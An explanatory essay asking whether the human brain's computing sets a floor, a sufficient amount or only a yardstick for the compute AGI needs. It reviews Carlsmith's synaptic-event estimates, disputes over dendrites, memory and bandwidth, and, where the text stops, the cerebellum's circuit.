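# Does the brain's efficiency bound the computing power needed for artificial general intelligence?

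## What it would mean for the brain to set a bound

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The human brain is the only known system that can do this, so researchers who ask how much computing power AGI would need often start from an estimate of how much computing the brain does. They disagree about what the estimate can establish. If the brain is so efficient that nothing could do its work with less computing, the estimate is a minimum, and AGI is impossible on less powerful computers. If the brain is only one way of doing the work, AGI might need far less, though the first versions might still use far more.

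One of the two main challenges to the idea of a minimum comes from robots. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, holds most of the brain's neurons, yet robots already move fluidly with a few onboard processors. If a few chips can do the work of that much tissue, an estimate based on the whole brain overstates the computing power a machine needs.

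The other challenge is that brains learn inefficiently. A person takes about two decades to become a competent adult, and the brain evolved for survival rather than for science or programming. Better software could therefore reach the same abilities with less computation than a brain uses.

### Neurons, operations and memory

The brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a short electrical pulse that runs along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it meets other cells. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in how strongly they pass on a signal. Experience changes their strength, which is a large part of how the brain learns. One spike arriving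 at one synapse is a synaptic event, the usual unit for counting the brain's operations.

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine does each second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip from 2017, can reach 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) FLOP/s. Using this unit for the brain doesn't require assuming that neurons do arithmetic. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many FLOP/s would let a computer turn the same inputs into the same outputs as a brain, by any method. Carlsmith judged 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough.

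A computer also needs memory to hold its program and whatever it has learned. It needs memory bandwidth too, which is the rate at which data can move between the memory and the units that do the arithmetic. With too little of either, the arithmetic units sit idle.

Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system at a useful speed. Training compute is the total FLOP spent to produce the system by learning. The two can differ greatly. According to figures Carlsmith cites, the image classifier ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many. A V100 at full speed could label ten thousand pictures a second but would need more than a day to train the classifier.

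The brain's counterpart to training compute is lifetime compute, which is its FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds a person spends growing up and learning. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that works at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

### Floor, sufficient amount, yardstick

"Bound" can mean several things here. Let B be the brain's running compute, and M the least running compute with which some program could do the full range of intellectual work.

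- A floor: M is at least about as large as B, so that AGI is impossible with much less than a brain's computing.
- A sufficient amount: M is no larger than B, so that a brain's worth of computing would be enough if one knew the right program.
- A yardstick: B is a reference figure for guessing how much AGI will need, with no claim that it is either a floor or enough.

The brain is evidence about how much computing power is sufficient for general intelligence. People are generally intelligent, so general intelligence is possible for something that does B's worth of work each second. The conclusion that someone could build and use a machine that achieves this with the same amount of work requires two further premises.

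One is that somebody finds the right program. People can have a working example and its wiring diagram and still not know its program. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. In machine learning, finding the program mostly means training it, so a computer big enough to run AGI may be much too small to train it.

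The other premise is that chips can run the program with resources similar to the brain's. An estimate in FLOP/s assumes that the chips also have enough memory and bandwidth, which they may not. On Carlsmith's figures, ten V100s would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s.

How much this matters is open to dispute. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) sets a higher test for AGI, which is doing science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The essay estimates that an adult has learned 10 gigabytes of information or less, a limit its author raised to 100 gigabytes in 2024. One to four V100s could hold that. The two answers differ by about three orders of magnitude or more, entirely because one counts synapses and the other counts the information they store.

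The same essay describes the brain's computing as an upper bound on what AGI needs. It treats this as common ground between people who expect AGI to become far more efficient than the brain and people who expect it to stay far less efficient for a long time. Both groups can accept the bound because it applies to M, the least computing that any program would need. Engineers' first attempts could still exceed B by any factor.

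A floor is a much stronger claim, and no fact about a single working example can establish it. Carlsmith gives the example of a town that wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one, an old bridge made of 100,000 bricks. Counting the bricks shows that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would stand with 60,000 or 5,000, because a minimum must hold for all possible bridges. More careful counting would not settle this, and neither would finding that every brick in the old bridge bears weight, since a different design might not need those bricks.

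To establish a lower bound on the computation a task needs, an argument has to cover every method of doing the task. For example, any program that finds the largest of 100 different numbers by comparing them two at a time needs at least 99 comparisons, because each of the other 99 numbers has to be the smaller one in at least one comparison.

Arguments of this kind exist for intelligence, but the minimums they give are low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has claimed that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind running at human speed onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* relays the objection that a mind that sees in real time must do at least a few operations on every pixel of every video frame, which is already too much for the chip. For video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second, three operations per pixel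 come to about 28 million a second. A system that has to process every pixel does need at least that much, but it is more than seven orders of magnitude below 10¹⁵.

The brain itself could bear on the floor in one way. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Carlsmith's study, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of its resources. If that is true of even one task that AGI must do, M is close to B. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Supporting it would take some reason, from outside the brain, to think that no other method could do better. We have no such reason in the example of the town with one bridge.

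Someone who uses the brain as a yardstick claims much less. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) measures a civilisation's computing in "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It uses the figure to give readers a unit they can picture, and says it doesn't mean to suggest that this much digital computing would reproduce a mind. Used this way, the figure can hardly be wrong, and it can't be used to predict anything.

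Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objects to expecting AGI at about the time when computers match the brain's estimated computing power. He points out that the same reasoning would apply to power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and brains clearly use energy differently, and he argues that they will use computation just as differently.

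He also gives the forecaster's best reply, that human engineers are not so incompetent compared with evolution and will probably need no more than one or two orders of magnitude of extra computing power. This is a claim about engineers, so we have to judge it by what they have achieved rather than by the size of the brain.

### Four things called efficiency

People who call the brain efficient, or inefficient, may be talking about any of four quantities.

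Energy efficiency is the number of operations done per joule. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain would do 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. A V100, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 300 watts, does about 3 × 10¹¹. On these numbers, the brain is roughly 150 times more efficient.

Operations per task is the amount of computing a method needs to do a job once. The brain can be very inefficient by this measure. A person who multiplies two long numbers mentally uses a great many spikes on something a computer does in one FLOP, as Carlsmith points out, although he adds that evolution never optimised the brain for multiplication and that recognising predators or food would be a fairer test. The choice of method can affect performance more than the speed of the machine. The Super Nintendo games console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate its circuits perfectly in software struggled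 to run the games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a clock speed a thousand times higher, while looser imitations had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

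A learner is more compute-efficient if it needs fewer operations to reach a given level of skill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models are very roughly 100,000 times less efficient than people by this measure, counting the computation a brain has used by adulthood. It also predicts that the best possible software would be far more efficient than the brain. The argument that learning efficiency could exceed the brain's therefore depends on software that could exist, rather than on the language models in this comparison.

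A result about one of these quantities says nothing about another until someone supplies the link. For energy and operations the link is simple arithmetic:

energy per task = operations per task ÷ operations per joule

Physics limits the number of operations per joule, but the number of operations a task takes depends on the program. If a program did the brain's work with a thousandth of the brain's operations, a chip with a thousandth of the brain's energy efficiency could run it on the brain's 20 watts.

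The essay *Brain Efficiency* treats energy, space, speed, circuits and learning as separate kinds of efficiency, and leaves aside the efficiency of the brain's learned software. It concludes that if brains are efficient, AGI first becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips. This is the closest the debate comes to a lower bound on computing power, but it follows only if AGI needs about as many operations as a brain, a premise that is easy to overlook. The essay gets that premise from defining AGI by parity with the brain. The conclusion would not apply to a system that matched what people can do without doing as much computation as their brains.

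Learning has a similar identity:

training compute = amount of experience × operations per unit of experience

People learn from little experience, but this does not show that they learn with little computation. Suppose one learner masters a skill from 1,000 examples, using 10¹² operations on each, while another needs a million examples but uses only 10⁸ operations on each. The first uses 10¹⁵ operations in total and the second uses 10¹⁴, so the second learner needs a thousand times as many examples but only a tenth of the computation.

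Some comparisons mix the quantities. *More than MACs* (2025) counts the energy used by the whole human body, at about 100 watts, and finds that 25 years of life use about 22 megawatt-hours, as much as training a language model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). This total combines how much the learner experiences, how much it computes on each piece of experience and how much energy each operation takes, so it cannot show which of the three accounts for the difference between the person and the model.

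### The argument for a floor

With these distinctions in place, the case that the brain sets a minimum comes apart into claims that one can check separately.

1. Researchers can estimate the brain's operations per second closely enough for the figure to be useful.
2. The cerebellum, which holds most of the neurons, does a matching share of the brain's computing, and AGI would have to do that share too.
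3. Where machines already match a bodily skill such as walking, they need about as many operations as the nervous tissue that does the same job.
4. The brain's energy use per operation is close to the physical minimum.
5. People learn with about as little experience, and as few operations, as any learner could.
6. No program that engineers could write or train would do the brain's work with far fewer operations than the brain uses.
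7. Forecasts that took the brain as their guide have come out about right.

Conclusion: AGI needs at least roughly the brain's running compute, and training it takes at least roughly a person's lifetime compute.

Premises 1 and 6 would be enough to support the part of the conclusion about the compute needed to run AGI, but the part about training also needs premise 5. Premise 4 concerns energy, so it matters to the number of operations only if premise 6 holds. Premise 7 concerns how well the brain has worked as a yardstick, and even a good record would not make the brain a lower bound.

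The challenge from robots targets premises 2 and 3. If it succeeds, it is also a counterexample to premise 6, but only for the part of the brain's work that robots have taken over. People can use neuron counts alone to argue for either side. In *The Cerebellum*, Feng reports that people cite the cerebellum's 60 billion neurons, compared with roughly 15 billion in the cerebral cortex, as proof that AGI must be much further off than it looks. He rejects this inference because most of the cerebellum's neurons are very small and simple.

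The challenge from learning applies to premise 5, and also to premise 6 where better learning would produce a program that needs less computing. Neither challenge affects the claim that a brain's worth of computing would be enough. That claim needs only premise 1, the right program, and chips that can run it, so it would hold even if everything else on the list were false.

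## How many operations per second the brain performs

The argument for a floor assumes that researchers can estimate the brain's operations per second closely enough to be useful. Past estimates differ enormously, mostly because people disagree about how much of the brain's detail matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a coarse model of groups of neurons would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while a model that followed the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³.

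After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith tried to narrow down the number of operations per second with four methods. He counted the signals that pass between brain cells and estimated how much computing it would take to reproduce each one. He compared parts of the brain with programs that do similar jobs. He also looked at how much computing the brain's energy supply could support and, more briefly, at how fast the brain moves information. His preferred figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rests mainly on counting signals.

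### Counting synaptic events

The count multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per synaptic event

A neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average, so 100 billion neurons have between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

The spike rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, based on Lennie's 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings often show higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1, which gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

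The simplest way to model a spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a program can reproduce this by adding one number to another. The numbers don't need to be very precise. Most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are about five bits or less, whereas a standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers.

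Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP. A real synapse's effect on the voltage changes over some 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 estimate, budgeted 40 FLOP for this and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith went higher to leave room for complications he might have missed. The two ends of his range are then:

- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

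A tenth of a V100 would supply the low figure, and 1,000 V100s would supply the high one. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, partly because he found the reasons to go lower stronger than the reasons to go higher. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. He says his choices of "low" and "high" are not principled, so the range is better read as one informed person's judgement than as a statistical error bar.

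The choice that most affects this calculation is to count operations at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often once a millisecond. At one FLOP per update, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith argues that a synapse with no incoming spike has nothing to compute, and that wasted updates are an engineering problem with today's hardware.

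The engineering problem is large, however. Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, described it in a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He accepts about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. But graphics chips reach their advertised speed only when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, and each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. If a programmer fills the gaps with zeros, 10¹⁴ synapses become 10¹⁵, and updating them 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. On his account, a graphics chip would need to perform a thousand operations for each synaptic event.

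### Firing, learning and slower signals

A neuron must also turn its inputs into a decision about whether to fire. Neurons are at least a thousand times rarer than synapses, so this might look negligible. But if a model recomputes every neuron each millisecond, while the average synapse receives a spike once a second or less, the cost of the neurons catches up. It then depends on how detailed the model of a neuron has to be. Carlsmith compares several:

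| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10² | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents through the cell's membrane | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer artificial network trained to imitate one cortical neuron | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
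| Detailed biophysical model of one cortical neuron | 10¹³ (very rough) | 10²⁴ |

The estimates for the three models that need the least computation happen to span the same range as those for the synapses, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary, and believes many computational neuroscientists would agree.

Nobody can directly calculate how much computation learning adds, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith uses known learning methods as a guide. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. The brain's energy use also suggests that learning doesn't add vastly more computation. Ordinary signalling uses more than half of the energy in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, leaving less than half for learning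 and everything else. Many of the changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappear and form over two weeks. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event covers learning as well.

Carlsmith also leaves out several other kinds of signal. Some chemicals spread slowly through the brain and affect whole groups of cells, so a model needs few operations to represent them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but on one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy. Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between two neurons, are harder to dismiss. A model might have to update them every millisecond, and each would then need as many operations as a thousand ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as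 minor, which is weaker support than he has for the rest of the calculation.

### Computation inside dendrites

The largest disagreement is about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. In the simplest models, dendrites only pass signals to the cell body. In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, included computation inside dendrites and other parts of the neuron, and estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure.

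Dendrites pass signals along, but they can also produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body. Spikes use energy, and the brain has little to spare, so the dendritic spikes probably serve some purpose.

The strongest evidence Carlsmith found for a high figure is an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial networks to imitate a single neuron. They fed random spikes into a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron with 1,278 synaptic inputs, and trained the networks to predict its voltage and output spikes at each millisecond. An accurate match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculates that this network does about ten million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. One such network for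 each of the brain's neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's total.

The difficulty came from currents that depend on NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed these currents, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper limit and think a much smaller one might work. They also required very exact predictions, though the brain may not depend on the precise voltage of each cell. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used a much simpler two-layer network to imitate a different detailed model of a cortical neuron. It accounted for 94% of the variation in the model's responses, compared with 82% for a single-layer network.

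Even if the large network were the smallest that could predict the neuron, the neuron might not do that much useful computing. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to teach a real cortical neuron a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be very strong evidence for Dettmers's side. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that the neuron would succeed.

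A more general reply to Dettmers comes from the shape of dendrites. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that most of what dendrites do amounts to adding up groups of inputs and applying some simple non-linear function to each sum, for example passing on the result only if it is above zero. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, charging 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each non-linear function:

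- Without dendrites: 1,000 additions + 10 = 1,010 FLOP
- With ten branches of 100 inputs each: 10 × (100 + 10) for the branches, then 10 + 10 at the cell body = 1,120 FLOP

The branches add only about 11% to the computation. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more of these branch functions than inputs, so the computation can rise at most about elevenfold.

Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. The example counts operations for every input at every step, whereas his main calculation counts them only for spikes that arrive. If a model has to recompute each branch every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise his estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The tree argument still limits the increase. With 10¹⁵ synapses, 11 FLOP for each and an update every millisecond, the total is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a hundredth of Dettmers's figure. To reach 10²¹, dendrites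 would have to do more computation than Amodei's description allows.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Another way to estimate the brain's operations per second is to find a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, count the operations per second the program needs, and scale that up to the whole brain. This method doesn't require deciding which details of a neuron matter.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many calculations per second a computer would need to match the retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec treated each fibre as carrying detections of edges or movement in one small patch of the image. In his experience with robot vision, a program needed about 100 calculations for one such detection. He assumed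 ten detections a second for each fibre, because people stop seeing separate frames at about that rate.

10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and multiplied it by his estimate for the retina to get 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

The result depends heavily on how the estimate is scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec defended scaling by size on the grounds that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the rest of the brain have different kinds of tissue, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith finds that scaling by neurons lowers Moravec's figure to between 10¹² and 10¹³ operations per second, while scaling by synapses raises it to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

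Moravec also left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that one of these networks needs 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and another needs 10⁸, compared with 1,000 in Moravec's calculation. Scaling these estimates up to the brain gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

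Carlsmith suspects that the newer networks use more computing than the retina's task requires. One of them uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can identify the main object in ten colour pictures a second, each 224 by 224 pixels, with about half as much computing. Predicting a cell's spikes is a different task from seeing, though, and may well require more computing.

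Carlsmith based his own comparison, with the visual cortex, on that classifier. EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person and takes 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To estimate the figure for the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess two more numbers. In his middle case, he supposed that recognising objects uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's, and that a program as reliable as human vision would need 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2, or 10¹² FLOP/s. Dividing that by the share of the brain gives between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. His other guesses gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

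He describes these guesses as "very made-up" and gives this approach less weight than the count of synaptic events. The visual cortex does much besides naming objects. In mice, the animal's own movements also affect the activity of neurons there that respond to images. It may not make sense to ask what fraction of the visual cortex's work a classifier does.

The estimate also depends on the choice of task. Programs that locate several objects in a picture can need 300 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. Eric Drexler applied the same approach to speech recognition, assuming that it occupies at least 0.1% of the brain, and got only 10¹² FLOP/s. Carlsmith concludes that only fairly extreme guesses would push the visual cortex comparison well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which he takes as weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

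### Energy and communication

The brain's energy supply suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. An ordinary computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases, so an ideal one running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not treat this as a strict limit, since in principle a computation can be long and difficult without erasing much. But most of the experts he asked about it expected the true requirement to be well below it, which is one reason he considers figures above 10²¹ unlikely.

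The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how quickly signals travel between its parts. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that signals in the brain cross between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections each second. It then looked at how many FLOP/s some existing computers have for each connection they can follow per second. If the brain had the same ratio, it would do the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate. Its weak point is the assumption that the ratio applies to brains, since the ratio reflects how engineers chose to build a handful of machines.

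### Copying the brain and doing its job

All the estimates that start from neurons and synapses measure the computation needed to copy the brain's parts, which can be much greater than the computation needed to do what those parts accomplish together.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes that cause a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. AGI does not require even a simulation of a particular brain, because it only has to do the same range of work.

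In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also get the same answer by simulating the calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors and wires as the chip multiplies, but this would take orders of magnitude more work. The exact imitation of the Super Nintendo was slow for the same reason. An even more literal program simulates every transistor in very old games. In 2011, the fastest PC available could not run *Pong* (1972) at full speed this way.

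Carlsmith tried his method on a computer chip, the V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip can do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

The brain shows signs of similar redundancy. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If only those variables matter, a program could track them and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith wrote that he would investigate this first if he had more time. He adds that an estimate could also be too low, because a model of the wrong parts might need little computation but leave out something essential.

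Byrnes uses this reasoning to lower the estimate. He takes the low end of nearly every range in Carlsmith's calculation. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses, because the higher count is based on every neuron having as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1, and he considers one FLOP per event sufficient because, on one plausible account, dendrites perform simple logical operations. This gives about 10¹³ FLOP/s, or at most 10¹⁴. He would then divide by perhaps 100, because a program that used the brain's methods directly would not have to imitate neurons. The result would be between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, so he calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper limit for AGI. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card would be enough to run AGI at human speed, even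 by his demanding standard that AGI must do science as well as von Neumann.

Few people gave estimates that low at the time. In January 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that a system that matched people on an easier test would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated.

Byrnes acknowledges that he has no justification for the factor of 100. The chip examples show that such a factor can be very large, but engineers know how those chips work and can write the efficient program, while nobody yet knows the efficient program for the brain. Byrnes's main worry is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of computing, and will make up for it with bigger machines.

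### Memory and bandwidth

A computer that does enough operations per second may still be unable to store the brain's information or fetch it in time. People who simulate large brains already face this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics chip can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and that large clusters have run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. At the scale of mammals, the main hardware limits are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, rather than processing power, although a shortage of data about real brains is a more fundamental obstacle. In an earlier brain simulation, Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program recalculated the connections at every time step.

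AGI may not need to store every synapse, because people may have learned much less than their synapses could hold. Byrnes reached his original figure of 10 gigabytes by comparing people with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it holds 100 times as much general knowledge as any person, so a person would hold about one gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate the same amount.

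This implies only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes attributes this to synapses doing calculations as well as storing information. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand calculations, it may need a thousand synapses to store that fact. A computer can store the fact once and look it up each time.

A reader objected that the comparison with GPT-3 is circular because it assumes that a language model of that time already stored everything human-level language ability requires. Byrnes corrected his estimate to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after another reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word, which would take about 3 gigabytes even with good compression, and possibly much more.

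Byrnes also acknowledged that he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of tentative ideas, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one. It could discard most of these only once it had finished learning. Byrnes expects AGI to keep learning, though he guesses that the extra capacity would matter in fewer than 1% of synaptic events.

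Cannell raises a different objection, that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. A compact neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene has to use all its parameters to work out any single point, while a larger data structure organised for searching needs to look up only a few entries. He thinks the brain uses many synapses partly to save operations, so a program that fitted the same knowledge into 10 gigabytes would need many more operations than the brain does.

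Byrnes answered by comparing the brain with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly and so, by this argument, should use more operations than the brain for similar work. He estimated that running the model once forwards and once backwards takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the parts of the cortex that handle language perform a tenth of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, they would use ten times as many operations in the 0.3 seconds he allowed for one thought. Cannell replied with a lower figure for the brain and a higher one for GPT-3, which made the two roughly equal. Neither calculation can settle the matter, because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes as much as one human thought.

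The disagreement affects how many chips AGI would need. Cannell assumes that a machine running a model with 10¹⁴ synapses has to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹², so the machine would need 100 of them. On Byrnes's original estimate, one card could read everything a person knows 100 times a second. With the corrected limit of 100 gigabytes, this falls to ten times a second, and the knowledge no longer fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes doubts that a mind has to search everything it knows for each thought, since people often fail to remember something until they get a hint. He kept his 75% estimate but now thinks memory bandwidth could be a serious constraint.

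## What the cerebellum does and how much of the brain's computing it accounts for

Most of the cerebellum's neurons have very few synapses, so its share of the brain's computing may not match its share of the neurons. It also shares the control of movement with other parts of the brain, and contributes to language and thought. These facts weaken the challenge from robots, which rests on the assumptions that the two shares match and that the cerebellum's work is controlling movement.

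### The circuit

Signals pass through the cerebellum mostly in one direction, along a small circuit that repeats across its whole surface. They arrive on mossy fibres, which come from many other parts of the nervous system. According to *Modulation, Plasticity and Pathophysiology of the Parallel Fiber-Purkinje Cell Synapse*, these fibres carry almost every kind of information the brain and spinal cord handle.

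Each mossy fibre feeds about 500 granule cells, the tiny cells that make up nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* reports that a granule cell receives input from only four or five mossy fibres. Each cell therefore responds to its own small combination of signals. One cell might combine the position of the elbow with a command to straighten the arm. Few granule cells are active at any moment, which may keep learning in one task from interfering with another.

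A granule cell's output fibre rises towards the surface and splits into two branches, called parallel fibres, that run in opposite directions. Parallel fibres pass through the dendrites of many Purkinje cells, which are among the largest neurons in the brain, and connect with about half of the cells they cross. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, found that the dendrites of a single human Purkinje cell have a total length of six or seven centimetres.

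Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex, the folded outer layer of the cerebellum. When a Purkinje cell fires, it inhibits neurons in the nuclei deep inside the cerebellum, and when it pauses, those neurons can fire more. The nuclei send signals to the rest of the brain, including the motor areas of the cerebral cortex.

Purkinje cells also receive input from climbing fibres, which come from the inferior olive, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem. Busch and Hansel describe the signals on these fibres as prediction errors. These signals change the strength of the synapses between parallel fibres and the Purkinje cell, so the cell responds differently when the same situation recurs. This resembles supervised learning in artificial networks, where a system gives an answer, receives a correction and adjusts.

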